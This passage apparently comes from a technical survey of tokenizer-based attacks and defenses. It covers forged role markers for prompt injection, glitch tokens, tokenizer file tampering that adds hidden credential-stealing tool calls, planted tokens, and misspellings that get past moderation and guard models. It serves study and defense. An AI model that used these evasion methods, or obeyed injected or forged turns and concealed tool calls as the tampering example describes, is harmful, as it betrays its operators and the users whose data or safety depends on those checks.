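| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.0% | 100% | 99.0% |

Yang and colleagues point out that the defense leaves the marker's text and the instruction inside the user's current turn. With real identifiers, the instruction sits in a system turn that has already ended, and the forged text then opens a new, empty user turn. The first three models in the table seem to give little weight to an instruction in that position, since they followed it less often than the same instruction with no marker. The defense therefore strengthened an attack that was poorly designed for those models. An attacker gains little from this, because a forged user turn already worked nearly every time without the defense.

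Zhan and colleagues found the opposite for forged system turns on the same Llama model. In their main test, the attack succeeded 98.2 percent of the time with real identifiers and 39.7 percent without them. They placed the forgery in a tool result and counted a success when the model called a tool that the attacker had named. The forgery's location may explain why the findings differ. Instructions in a user message already have some authority, but those in a tool result should have little, so an attacker gains more by making them look like a system turn.

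Two other model families in Zhan's test also lost 39 to 66 points without the identifiers, but Qwen3-8B lost at most 8. Qwen apparently recognized the forged turn from its text while reasoning, since turning its reasoning off widened the gap from 8 to 50 points. (Splitting a marker also makes the input longer. Zhan and colleagues checked this by adding the same number of tokens elsewhere in the text, which changed success by no more than 1.7 points.)

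The effect seems to come from the marker's embedding. When Zhan and colleagues replaced only that embedding in Llama with the embedding of the most similar ordinary token, the attack still succeeded 98.4 percent of the time. Attackers can therefore get around the defense by typing ordinary tokens with similar embeddings. The defense stops forged identifiers completely, but attackers who searched for the best replacement kept most of the attack's success, which fell by only 1.6 to 12.2 points on four models.

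#### When the system message warns the model

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with a warning in the system message to treat the user's message as data. On Ministral, the warning stopped the plain instruction completely, but a forged user turn still succeeded 99 percent of the time. Nameless tokenization reduced that rate to 23.3 percent. The pattern was similar on Llama. On Qwen3.8-27B, the success rate of forged tool results fell from 53.4 to 0.7 percent.

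The warning applies to the user's message. A real end-of-turn token makes that message appear to be over, so text after it seems to fall outside the warning. Without the identifier, the forged turn remains part of the message and the warning still applies. If there is no warning, the attacker has little need for the identifier, because most of the models often follow instructions in the message anyway. Averaged over the five models, the defense lowered the success of forged user turns by about 27 points with the warning and 7 points without it.

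The warning's effect varied greatly between models. It stopped nearly everything on Gemma and almost nothing on GPT-OSS-20B, with or without the defense.

#### Limits of the experiments

Yang's attack rates come from five models, three kinds of short task and two injected instructions, and the warning was a single sentence. The rates help separate the effect of a marker's appearance from the effect of its identifier, but they aren't estimates of how often an attack would succeed against a real help desk. An attack there might also have to get past other checks and make the system do something more harmful than print a code.

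The largest hosted models, which were not among these five, can also mistake imitation markers for real turns. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models carried out a task when the request came from the user and when it came from a fake user turn inside a tool result. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6 percent of the tasks requested by the user and 29.7 percent of those requested in the fake turn. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8 and 47.8 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 was less susceptible, at 34.8 and 22.0 percent. These tests let the attacker put any characters into the tool result, which some real tools would prevent.

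### Deleting, masking and escaping markers

A simpler way to keep markers out of messages is to change the text before tokenizing it. The software can delete each marker, mask it with a placeholder, or escape it by replacing its characters with full-width look-alikes.

Deletion has to be repeated because removing one fake marker can create another. If someone types @@sys@@system@@tem@@, deleting the marker in the middle leaves @@system@@. Chen and colleagues therefore run their filter until the text stops changing. Their filter also deletes pairs of hash signs, because a fake marker made with them had worked fairly well. This can damage harmless text, since many documents use a pair of hash signs to mark a heading.

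To measure such damage, Yang and colleagues wrote 200 questions about blocks of text that contained the model's own markers. The model had to copy the block, name the first marker, count the markers, or replace them with another word. The last column shows how many questions the models answered correctly, and the other columns show how often each attack succeeded when the system message contained no warning.

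| Treatment | Forged user turn | Forged tool result | Forged system turn | Questions about markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 33.1% | 46.9% | 8.5% |
| Deleting | 74.6% | 34.0% | 64.5% | 2.2% |
| Masking | 77.8% | 64.4% | 61.8% | 23.0% |
| Escaping | 94.7% | 23.8% | 59.7% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 92.8% | 7.4% | 68.0% | 59.9% |

Standard tokenization also did badly on the questions, partly because a model that tries to copy an end-of-turn marker ends its own reply. Nameless tokenization had the best total, although masking did better on replacing markers (50.0 percent against 41.6), a task that masking itself partly does.

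Deleting or masking control markers reduced forged user turns more than nameless tokenization did, because it removes the marker's text as well as its identifier. This advantage holds only against attackers who copy the markers exactly. These filters would miss a misspelled marker, and attacks that use one succeed 93 percent of the time.

Damage to legitimate text matters more for some services than for others. A help desk for software developers might receive logs full of markers, while a pharmacy's help desk would rarely receive one. The questions used artificial text, so they can't show how often markers appear in real messages.

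### Training models to separate instructions from data

Tokenizer fixes can't stop an instruction written in plain words, so researchers also train models to ignore instructions found in data. Chen and colleagues combined the two approaches in StruQ. They separated the trusted prompt from the data with new control tokens, filtered those tokens' spellings out of the data, and trained the model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples whose data contained an extra instruction, sometimes after a fake answer. The model learned to respond only to the trusted prompt.

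On a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the success rate of attacks that copied the markers exactly fell from 96 percent to zero, and the quality of ordinary answers barely changed. But an attack that used the model's internal calculations to optimize its text still succeeded 58 percent of the time, down from 97 percent.

Later methods have had clearer drawbacks. SecAlign, developed by some of the same researchers, trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether defended models still process such text as data, for example by translating a question in a document instead of answering it. Two Llama models with SecAlign avoided answering the inserted question 99.3 percent of the time. However, they ignored it altogether in 26 and 29 percent of cases, compared with 8 and 4 percent before the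 training. In a translation task, ignoring the question would leave the translation incomplete.

SecAlign can also make a model worse at prompts unlike those in its training data. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of difficult questions, each preceded by five solved examples. Its accuracy was 56.3 percent without SecAlign and 16.1 percent with it, although SecAlign did not lower accuracy when they left out the examples. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that defended models handled the first task in a prompt normally but often refused a harmless second one. *RAISED* (2026) reports that such training can also leave a task unfinished if the next step depends on guidance in a tool's output.

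Other methods change how the model represents untrusted text. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, so that the model can distinguish them from instructions from its first layer onward. A model trained this way resisted almost all of Yang and colleagues' attacks, even with a standard tokenizer. But its accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7 percent, compared with 86.1 percent for a similar model without the method. Shilov and colleagues found that their ASIDE model completed only 10 percent of the tasks in a test that required tools.

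Shilov and colleagues propose a smaller change. A model's *attention heads* control how strongly it draws on earlier tokens, and the new method multiplies a head's weight on untrusted text by a learned number between 0 and 1. If a head weights a trusted and an untrusted token equally, multiplying the untrusted token's weight by 0.1 changes the split from 50:50 to about 91:9. This requires training only 46,080 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B, and accuracy on the same difficult questions stayed at 54.8 percent. An attacking model trained to write injections succeeded at most 1 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent against SecAlign. An attacker with full access to a smaller model could still break the defense, but needed about three times as much computing power to succeed half the time.

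Training against one kind of forgery may not help with another. Edelman and colleagues found that models infer who wrote a passage partly from its style and partly from anything that looks like a marker. They trained Qwen3.5-27B not to be misled by style, but imitations of its own markers still fooled it. Training it against fake markers did not protect it against misleading style.

They therefore suggest detecting the confusion instead of trying to train it away. The service's software can always identify which text came from a tool, so a small classifier can use the model's internal numbers to flag when the model is treating part of that text as the user's. The classifier separated attacks from normal conversations almost perfectly in their tests. It can't detect an injected instruction that the model follows without mistaking who wrote it.

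## Faulty tokens, inflated token counts and altered tokenizer files

Forged control tokens work because the model learned a strong meaning for them in training, but other tokens can cause trouble because it learned almost nothing about them. A tokenizer can also turn a short text into a surprisingly large number of tokens, and someone who can edit its files can change what the model receives. An attacker can use any of these methods without disguising a request.

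### Tokens that training left out

Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from less text than they later use to train the model. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text but rare in the model's gets a token that hardly ever appears during training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls these *under-trained tokens*, though they are popularly known as glitch tokens.

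The title refers to " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-2 passed Land and Bartolo's test on this token. GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different data, failed it. A single document can create such a token, because BPE counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents contain it. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for programming, to one file that repeated a very long variable name.

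BPE also keeps the intermediate tokens it creates while building longer ones. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains both " TheNitromeFan", a username, and the fragment " TheNitrome". The tokenizer rarely outputs the fragment because it usually merges it into the longer token.

The embedding of an under-trained token stays near its starting values or shrinks toward zero, so the model gets little information about what the user typed. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o couldn't handle many such tokens. A model asked to repeat one might write something else and then fail to detect the difference, or it might repeat itself endlessly.

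#### Finding them

Land and Bartolo's method has three steps:

1. Decode every token and encode the result again. This identifies tokens that no text can produce, which the method sets aside along with tokens that hold only part of a character.
2. Rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their embeddings look.
3. Prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious 2 percent. A token counts as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1 percent.

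The ranking depends on how the model stores embeddings. Many models have one table for the tokens they receive and another for the tokens they write. If a token never appears in the input, a common training technique called weight decay shrinks its row in the input table toward zero, so a very short row is suspicious. Other models use a single table for both purposes. For these, the method takes u, the average row of tokens known to be unused, and compares every other row e with it:

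distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

The distance is 0 if the two rows point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A small distance is suspicious because, when tokens are never the right answer, training pushes all their rows in a similar direction.

To check the 2 percent cutoff, Land and Bartolo tested 49,575 tokens of the open model OLMo and confirmed 191 as under-trained. The top 2 percent (993 tokens) contained 175 of them. OLMo uses the same tokenizer as GPT-NeoX, but GPT-NeoX had only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, probably in part because its developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same data. In most of the models tested, under-trained tokens made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary.

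*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) looks for faulty tokens by searching for clusters of similar embeddings. On eight models, up to 99.44 percent of the tokens it flagged were faulty, but on average it found only 63.2 percent of all faulty tokens. *GlitchProber* (2024) uses the model's attention and the values in its middle layers. These methods need access to the model's internals, so outsiders studying a closed model have to rely on prompts.

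#### Newer models

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report much higher numbers in *GlitchPatch*. They asked ten models to repeat each token in their vocabulary, spell it and count its characters, and labeled a token a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. These tests flagged 11.9 to 19.5 percent of each vocabulary. They flagged 22,026 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 for Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

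Most of this difference probably comes from differences between the tests. A model can understand a token and still miscount its letters. The repetition test alone flagged 11,733 of Llama's tokens, but Tang and colleagues required an exact copy and included tokens with partial characters. The two sets of figures therefore don't show that under-training has become more common.

The failures can still affect ordinary users. One model correctly described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when the name was written as the single token "fortawesome".

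Deleting the merge that creates a faulty token can break other words. In Qwen3.8-27B, deleting the merge for "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", which the model had handled correctly. GlitchPatch instead leaves the tokenizer unchanged and replaces the faulty token's identifier with those of smaller tokens that spell the same text. It chooses this non-canonical tokenization for each faulty token by testing several splits on the model.

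GlitchPatch fixed 85.1 percent of the flagged tokens on average and leaves text without them unchanged. This may be simply because smaller tokens make spelling and counting easier, but GlitchPatch also fixed 82.2 percent of the tokens that had failed the repetition task. An operator would have to apply it after any re-encoding, which would otherwise restore the faulty token. The operator would also have to rebuild the list of replacements whenever the model's weights change.

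Tang and colleagues also inserted faulty tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent of them without the repair and 6.1 percent with it. The paper's main text doesn't give the rate for the same requests without faulty tokens, so it's unclear how much the tokens weakened the refusals.

#### Incomplete characters

Some tokens contain only part of a character. UTF-8, the usual way to store Unicode text, uses one byte for an English letter but three for the euro sign. A tokenizer that merges bytes can have a token for just the first two of those three. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024) paired such tokens in combinations that models would rarely have seen in training. The models often gave false or garbled answers about the resulting phrases. Tokenizing the same phrases differently reduced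 these failures by 90 percent on Llama 3.1, so the unusual text alone can't explain them.

Tokenizers can also lack a byte. *TokEval* (2026) explains that a BPE training program may start with only the bytes that occur in its sample, so the tokenizer can't represent any others. Land and Bartolo found that StarCoder2's tokenizer lacks one byte and replaces it with the end-of-text control token. No character currently assigned in Unicode uses that byte, so ordinary text won't trigger the problem, but an attacker could send the byte deliberately.

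A model can also output invalid byte sequences, which can break software that expects valid text. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that any byte-level vocabulary smaller than Unicode must either allow such sequences or leave some characters out.

#### How serious the danger is now

In *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs*, written for the AI security vendor HiddenLayer, Yeung (2026) says that faulty tokens could once make a model reveal or abandon its system instructions. Yeung's example comes from a game in which players attack and defend GPT-3.5's instructions. According to Yeung, the effect is now "often minimal" because of better training, but faulty tokens can still get a particular string past a blocklist.

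Tang and colleagues say the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but cite only user posts. The GPT-6 post is a bug report about endless repetition, which can have causes other than faulty tokens. The other, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, is about a short prompt of ordinary English words that appears to refer to missing text. Its author thinks Claude treats the prompt as incomplete and fills it in, which doesn't require a faulty token.

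Land and Bartolo reproduced the failures in commercial models, but none of these studies documents an attacker using a faulty token to harm a real service.

### Why equally long texts can cost different amounts

A common English word usually takes one token, but a tokenizer may split a single unfamiliar character into bytes. Yeung gives the example of invisible Unicode characters that take three or four tokens each in DeepSeek's tokenizer. A limit on the number of characters in a message therefore only loosely limits the number of tokens.

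This affects price, delay and the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. The table uses invented figures for a service that allows 2,000 characters per message. The service pays $2 per million input tokens, processes 5,000 tokens per second and has 5,000 tokens left in the context window after its instructions and retrieved documents.

| Invented example | Ordinary English | Poorly covered language | Rare invisible characters |
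|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per character | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| Tokens per message | 500 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Cost of 10,000 messages | $10 | $40 | $120 |
| Processing time per message | 0.1 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Share of available room | 10% | 40% | 120% |

The message made of invisible characters costs twelve times as much as the English one and doesn't fit in the context window. The service must either reject it or remove other text, such as earlier messages or retrieved documents. The delay could also be longer than the table indicates, because standard attention compares each token with all earlier tokens, so twelve times as many tokens require about 144 times as many comparisons.

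Only the last column describes an attack. The speaker in the middle column writes normally, but their text costs four times as much to process because the tokenizer's vocabulary suits other languages better. For such speakers, the extra cost is permanent. Alqahtani and colleagues blame these inflated token counts partly on the reuse of tokenizers for languages and subjects they don't fit.

Defenses against deliberately inflated token counts can worsen this inequality. A limit of 1,000 tokens per message would protect the invented service's budget, but it would allow 4,000 characters in English and only 1,000 in the other language. Blocking messages with many tokens per character could exclude that language entirely.

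An attacker can also inflate token counts without writing a strange message. FragToken does this by changing the model's weights, but editing the tokenizer's merge list is enough. If someone deletes the merge l+o from the toy list in the first section, "lower" becomes [l, o, w, er] instead of one token. The tokens still decode to the right word, so the text looks normal.

*When Tokenizers Drift*, by the security company Trend Micro, tested the effect of altering how a tokenizer merges text so that it produces more tokens. The test was a demonstration on small open models, whose weights were left unchanged, and did not investigate a real attack. Researchers ran identical inputs through the official and altered versions three times each and measured token counts, delay, projected cost and how much text fit into 4,000 tokens. Trend Micro cautions that the test sets were small and that results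 depend on the model and tokenizer.

A denial-of-service attack may not need a long text. According to Black Hat Europe's *Token Injection* (2025), a single prompt made only of control tokens can crash the software that runs a model.

### Changing the words behind the numbers

Altered files can also change the instructions a model receives. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* demonstrates this with a BERT tokenizer, in which "deny" has the identifier 9772 and "allow" has 3499. An attacker edits the file to give "deny" the identifier 3499 as well. The instruction "deny all unauthorized users" then reaches the model with the identifier for "allow". The edit doesn't change the model's weights, and the model processes the altered input correctly.

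An altered tokenizer can also change a model's output. If the model outputs the identifier for "deny", the tokenizer can decode it as "allow" for the person or program that receives the answer.

*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), also for HiddenLayer, describes attacks that alter the tokenizer of a model that uses tools. Changing one string in the tokenizer of Phi-4, an open Microsoft model, was enough to redirect web addresses through another server or replace a harmless command with a destructive one. In another test, the altered tokenizer added a second tool call to every call the model made, and the added call sent out passwords and access keys stored on the computer. The server that received them replied with an instruction not to mention the extra call, which the model followed.

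The attacker needs write access to the tokenizer file in the online repository or on the operator's computer. NVIDIA also mentions changing the file while a company builds its software, or making the program load a copy from another folder. This is far more access than a customer has, and someone with it may also be able to change the model or other software. But a tokenizer file is readable text, so a small, targeted edit is much easier than a comparable change to the weights. Fine-tuning usually keeps the same tokenizer, so a tampered file can spread to later models.

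Both accounts describe demonstrations, not real incidents. The harm depends on the rest of the system. In Divyanshu's example, the theft works only if the tool has permission to run commands and send data to an outside server, so stricter permissions could prevent it.

### Checking a tokenizer's files

A *checksum* is a short code calculated from a file's contents. An operator can record the checksum of an approved tokenizer file and detect later edits, because any edit will change the checksum. Each time the program loads a tokenizer file, it should compare the file's checksum with the recorded one, because an attacker could leave the approved file unchanged and point the program to a different one. This comparison can't reveal tampering that happened before the operator recorded the checksum.

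A digital signature lets users check who signed a downloaded file and whether anyone has changed it since. Divyanshu recommends signing the whole model package, including the tokenizer. But an attacker can also sign a model they publish under their own name, so a signature doesn't show that the signer is honest.

Versioning means recording exactly which tokenizer a service uses, so that the operator can compare versions and return to an earlier one. The record should include the tokenizing library as well as the tokenizer file, because a checksum of the file would not reveal a change in the library. Land and Bartolo found over 200 tokens for spaces and line breaks that OLMo's tokenizer could no longer produce, although the model seemed to have seen many of them in training. OLMo's developers traced this fault, which was not an attack, partly to an incompatible change in version 0.14 of the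 library.

Comparing the decoded text with the original input is less reliable. It can reveal NVIDIA's first edit, because 3499 now stands for both "deny" and "allow" and may decode to the wrong one. But if an attacker swapped the two identifiers, "deny" would become 3499 and decode back to "deny". The comparison would show no difference, even though the model would still receive its identifier for "allow". The test also misses a deleted merge. Encoding a set of test sentences and comparing the identifiers with those from a trusted copy is safer. NVIDIA recommends logging tokens as well as text because a log of text alone may look normal after an attack.

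### Moving tokens between models

These file checks don't protect developers who combine two models with different vocabularies. In *tokenizer transplantation*, developers add tokens from a *donor* model to a *base* model, which then needs an embedding for each new token. A common method approximates each new token's donor embedding as a weighted mixture of the donor's embeddings for tokens that both models have. It then applies the same weights to the base model's embeddings for those shared tokens.

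The same weights can have very different effects in the two models. Suppose a mixture subtracts one shared token from another. If their embeddings in the donor are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the result is (0, −0.1), which is small. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the base model, the result is (1, −1), about fourteen times as long. (These numbers are invented, and real embeddings have thousands of entries.)

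*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* exploits this difference with a planted token that the donor almost never writes but the base model writes often after the transplant. The attacker changes only the donor's tokenizer and adds one row to its embeddings. The researchers tested 65 pairs of models and also used one Gemma 2 donor against 13 base models, with a different planted row for each.

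Merging the result with a clean model left the planted row unchanged. Further fine-tuning mostly suppressed the token on prompts similar to the training data, but the token remained common on other prompts. The experiments show that an attacker can make an unwanted string appear in a model's output, which could ruin a service or embarrass its operator. The paper doesn't show that the attacker can make the model follow arbitrary instructions, and it reports no real attack.

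Checksums don't detect a token that the donor's publisher planted, because the file is exactly what the publisher released. The base model's files are also genuine, and testing the donor may reveal nothing because the token is inactive there. The researchers recommend that developers hold back or test newly created embeddings before using the combined model.

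## Content moderation

A forum's moderation filter receives tokens, while members read the text itself. A small change in spelling can therefore replace the tokens the filter has learned to flag and still leave the message readable. The claim that such attacks are dangerous has four premises, and two of them are easy to meet, since anyone can post (access) and people read past misspellings (understanding). Most of the doubt is about how often the filter fails and what happens to a post after it does.

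### Moving the spaces

In 2018, adding or removing spaces was enough to defeat many hate-speech classifiers. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven classifiers from earlier work, five that worked with whole words and two that worked with short runs of characters. They then altered the hateful posts in the test data. Two of the alterations changed only the word boundaries, one by putting a space inside each content word and the other by removing every space from the post.

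The table gives F1 scores on the hateful posts. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most hateful posts and flags few others. "Retrained" means that the training data also included posts altered in the same way.

| Classifiers | Original posts | Spaces added | Spaces added, retrained | Spaces removed | Spaces removed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based (5) | 0.43–0.76 | 0.04–0.43 | 0.34–0.66 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
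| Character-based (2) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.75–0.76 |

The word-based classifiers had a fixed list of words and replaced any other word with an "unknown" token. A post without spaces became a single unknown token, so the classifier received the same input for all such posts. Retraining didn't help, because each of these posts is one long word that will probably never appear again. The character-based classifiers were easy to fix by removing all spaces from both the training data and the posts to be checked. This made added or missing spaces irrelevant and lowered F1 by at most 0.03.

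This is close to the character-reading test from the second section, by which the boundary changes mostly count as attacks on tokenization. Adding unrelated harmless words to the end of a post doesn't count, because it lowered the character-based classifiers' scores to between 0.47 and 0.50.

The researchers also tested Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. They removed the spaces from nine rude sentences and added one friendly word to each, which lowered the scores from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37. Misspelled versions of the same sentences, which an earlier team had published in 2017, no longer worked nearly as well, apparently because Google had updated the service. A vendor can evidently fix the published examples and still be vulnerable to new variations.

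### The TokenBreak experiment

Today's guard models split an unfamiliar word into known parts instead of discarding it, so a post with no spaces no longer becomes a single unknown token. But the model can still split a word into the wrong parts. TokenBreak, an attack by Schulz and colleagues at HiddenLayer, adds letters to certain words. The researchers tested it on their nine guard models, one for each pairing of task and tokenizing method, with 1,000 samples each. The evasion rates below are shares of the samples that the classifier had detected in their original spelling.

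| Task | BPE | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 25.26% | 76.05% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | 2.09% | 11.90% | 0% |

The third task was spam, where the Unigram classifier resisted the attack as well.

The toy tokenizers from the first section show how this can happen. Suppose a filter has learned to flag the harmless word "lower", and someone disguises it by typing an s in front. BPE and WordPiece both turn "slower" into [sl, o, w, er], so the filter no longer receives the "lower" token it learned to flag. Unigram produces [s, lower], so the filter still receives that token.

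The same vocabulary suggests why WordPiece might do worse than BPE. WordPiece takes "sl" whenever the vocabulary contains it, whereas BPE does so only if the merge s+l comes before l+o in the list. An added first letter is therefore more likely to change how WordPiece splits a word. This may not explain the gap between 25 and 76 percent, because each figure comes from a single classifier.

### Is the tokenizer to blame?

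Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, HiddenLayer's own summary of the work, advise operators to choose models that use Unigram. They report that they could predict from a model's family whether the attack would work, since each family comes with its own tokenizer. (HiddenLayer sells a tool that identifies a model's family, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.)

A model's family would predict the result just as well if something other than the tokenizer were responsible. DeBERTa-v2 differs from BERT in its design and training as well as its tokenizer. Comparing XLM-RoBERTa with RoBERTa is somewhat fairer, because the two have much the same design but XLM-RoBERTa uses Unigram instead of BPE. Their training still differs, since XLM-RoBERTa was trained on text in about a hundred languages.

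The tokenizing method also leaves much of the variation between classifiers unexplained. The two BPE classifiers in the table differ by a factor of twelve, and the two WordPiece classifiers by a factor of six. The WordPiece classifier for prompt injection was harder to evade than the BPE classifier for toxic language. The task and the training data evidently matter a great deal. Breaking up a word does more damage to a filter that relies on one or two telltale words than to one that uses the whole sentence.

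Unigram is still vulnerable, despite the 0 percent result. TokenBreak leaves the original word intact inside the altered one, so Unigram can still split it out as a token. Misspellings such as "lwoer" or "lo wer" don't contain "lower". Even an added letter can break up a rare word. With the invented probabilities from the first section, Unigram chooses [s, lower] over [s, low, er] only if the probability of "lower" is above 0.004 × 0.03, or 0.00012. A rarer word would be split, and a filter may well need to recognize such words.

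Schulz and colleagues themselves cite an attack that works on Unigram. In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) got Prompt Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, to misclassify malicious prompts by exploiting the way Unigram splits text. Unigram's resistance to one kind of change is useful to know about, but it is far from enough to recommend Unigram in general.

Getting past a filter does not necessarily cause harm. Evans and colleagues at HiddenLayer put a BPE guard in front of a target and found that, in all three cases they checked, the guard caught the original text and missed the altered version. In the prompt-injection case, the target was a language model, which handled both versions in the same way. They write that the model could understand and act on both, but acknowledge that the test led to no undesirable output or action. The test therefore shows that a target can understand what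 a guard has missed, but not that harm follows. An insult that gets past a filter, however, hurts people as soon as they read it.

### Splitting with a second tokenizer

Schulz and colleagues also propose a defense that doesn't require retraining the guard. A Unigram tokenizer splits the text first, and the software then translates the pieces into the guard's tokens. In the toy example, a BPE guard would receive "slower" as [s, lower], which its own merge list would never produce. The mean evasion rate fell from 33.09 to 12.63 percent.

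That result is better evidence of the tokenizer's role than the comparison of nine classifiers, because the guard's weights stayed the same and only the splitting changed. Evasion fell by about 62 percent, so the tokenizer must account for much of the weakness in these guards, whatever other differences there are between the model families.

But more than a third of the evasion remained. One likely reason is that the guard learned from canonical tokens, so a stray "s" in front of a familiar word is still odd input. The defense in effect feeds the guard non-canonical tokenizations, even for ordinary messages, so before deploying the defense, an operator would need to check whether the guard starts to misjudge those messages.

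### Large language models as judges

A platform can also ask a large language model to judge each message. The evidence is mixed on whether this solves the problem, although these models encode far more information about spelling than a small classifier does.

In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested three such judges on jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a chat model give harmful answers), with and without emoji that split words into unfamiliar tokens. The figures are the average shares of attacks that got past the judge.

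| Judge | Passed without emoji | Passed with emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.05% | 90.48% |
| SelfDefend | 43.69% | 43.06% |
| SelfGrader | 2.51% | 2.18% |

Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe". SelfDefend asks a language model to pick out the parts of a message that break the rules. SelfGrader, which is Zhang and colleagues' own method, has a model grade each message from 0 to 100, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign. Instead of taking the number that the model would write, the software looks at the logits for all 101 possible grades and calculates an average grade from them. It then combines the two averages:

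score = ½ × malicious + ½ × (100 − benign)

and blocks the message if the score is above 50. A message with a malicious grade of 70 and a benign grade of 20 would score ½ × 70 + ½ × 80 = 75. The prompt also contains graded examples, which matter a lot. Without them, 70.27 percent of the ordinary attacks got through.

Zhang and colleagues write that emoji cause no degradation in SelfGrader, but this is true only on average. Emoji raised the share of human-written jailbreaks that got past it from 1.3 to 9.1 percent, and lowered the share on a set of multilingual prompts from 11.75 percent to zero. SelfGrader's success also depends partly on the model used as the judge. With an older model, Vicuna-13B, 55.2 percent of the human-written jailbreaks got past it even without emoji.

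An attack that gets past a filter doesn't always cause harm. With emoji, 20 percentage points more of the attacks got past Llama Guard, but the share that ended in a harmful answer fell from 9.20 to 6.72 percent, because the chat model behind the guard refused or misunderstood most of what came through. Excluding one kind of attack, which is spread over several turns, the average rose slightly, from about 6.5 to 7.3 percent. A forum has no such model behind its filter, so a post that gets through reaches people, who can ignore the emoji and read the message.

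Commercial products have the same problem. In 2025, researchers used character changes and automated word changes to evade six prominent guard systems, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard, with success rates of up to 100 percent.

#### Altered Chinese characters

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent test for forums, had 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, moderate Chinese posts before and after the shapes of the characters were changed. Some changes split a character into its visible components, and others replaced components with look-alikes from other scripts. A loose English equivalent is typing "rn" for "m".

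The changes raised the rate of missed harmful posts by 6.1 percentage points and the rate of wrongly flagged posts by 4.7 points. The models kept only 75.7 percent of the correct decisions they had made on the original posts. Accuracy over four categories understates this instability, since it fell by only 5 points because many wrong decisions became right.

People had little trouble reading the same characters. Two annotators looked at 572 altered characters without any context and identified the original 99.13 percent of the time, so readers did outperform the filter in this test. The researchers had already removed changes that made a character unrecognizable, so the figure doesn't cover every disguise a user might invent.

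Wang and colleagues also varied which part of a post they changed. Altering only the words that decided the label, such as an insult or the name of the group it was aimed at, did more damage than altering only the surrounding text. Altering a harm-related word also weakened a chat model's refusal more than altering a neutral one. Altering everything did the most damage.

The averages combine results from posts given to models as text and, for some models, also as pictures of text, which are not split into text tokens. The results therefore measure how well current models moderate disguised Chinese, and only partly measure how their tokenizers affect it.

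### How many more posts get through

Forum users were disguising words long before anyone named the practice TokenBreak. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 alterations that people had made in real texts. In *NoisyHate*, Ye and Le (2023) found that such alterations still misled BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective. Neither result shows what share of rule-breaking posts contain disguised words, which largely determines how much the weakness matters.

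A rough calculation needs four assumptions:

- A platform receives 10,000 violating posts a day.
- Its filter detects 78.5 percent of them in ordinary spelling.
- The authors of a tenth of the posts alter them, and the filter would have caught the same 78.5 percent of these.
- Of the altered posts that it would have caught, 76.05 percent escape, as with the WordPiece classifier for toxic language.

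The filter would catch 7,850 posts if nobody altered anything. The number of additional misses is

7,850 × 0.10 × 0.7605 ≈ 597

The filter already misses 2,150 posts a day, so its total rises to 2,747, an increase of 28 percent.

Each assumption could be far off. People who disguise their posts have often had one blocked before, so their posts may be the ones that the filter is good at catching. If it would have caught all 1,000 of them, about 760 would escape. On the other hand, 76.05 percent is what an automated attack achieved, and someone who changes a word by hand and posts it once will probably do worse. (Someone who keeps trying until the post appears may do better.)

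How well the filter works on ordinary text matters even more. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, the tool streamers on the video platform Twitch use to filter their live chat. They sent more than 107,000 comments from four collections to private channels they had created. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22 percent of the hateful comments, and 6.8 percent of those in two collections of hate expressed without slurs.

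The next table repeats the calculation with other values. The last row combines AutoMod's detection rate with an evasion rate from a different classifier, so it describes a hypothetical weak filter, not Twitch's.

| Detected in ordinary spelling | Evasion rate | Missed with no alterations | Extra misses, a tenth altered | Extra misses, half altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
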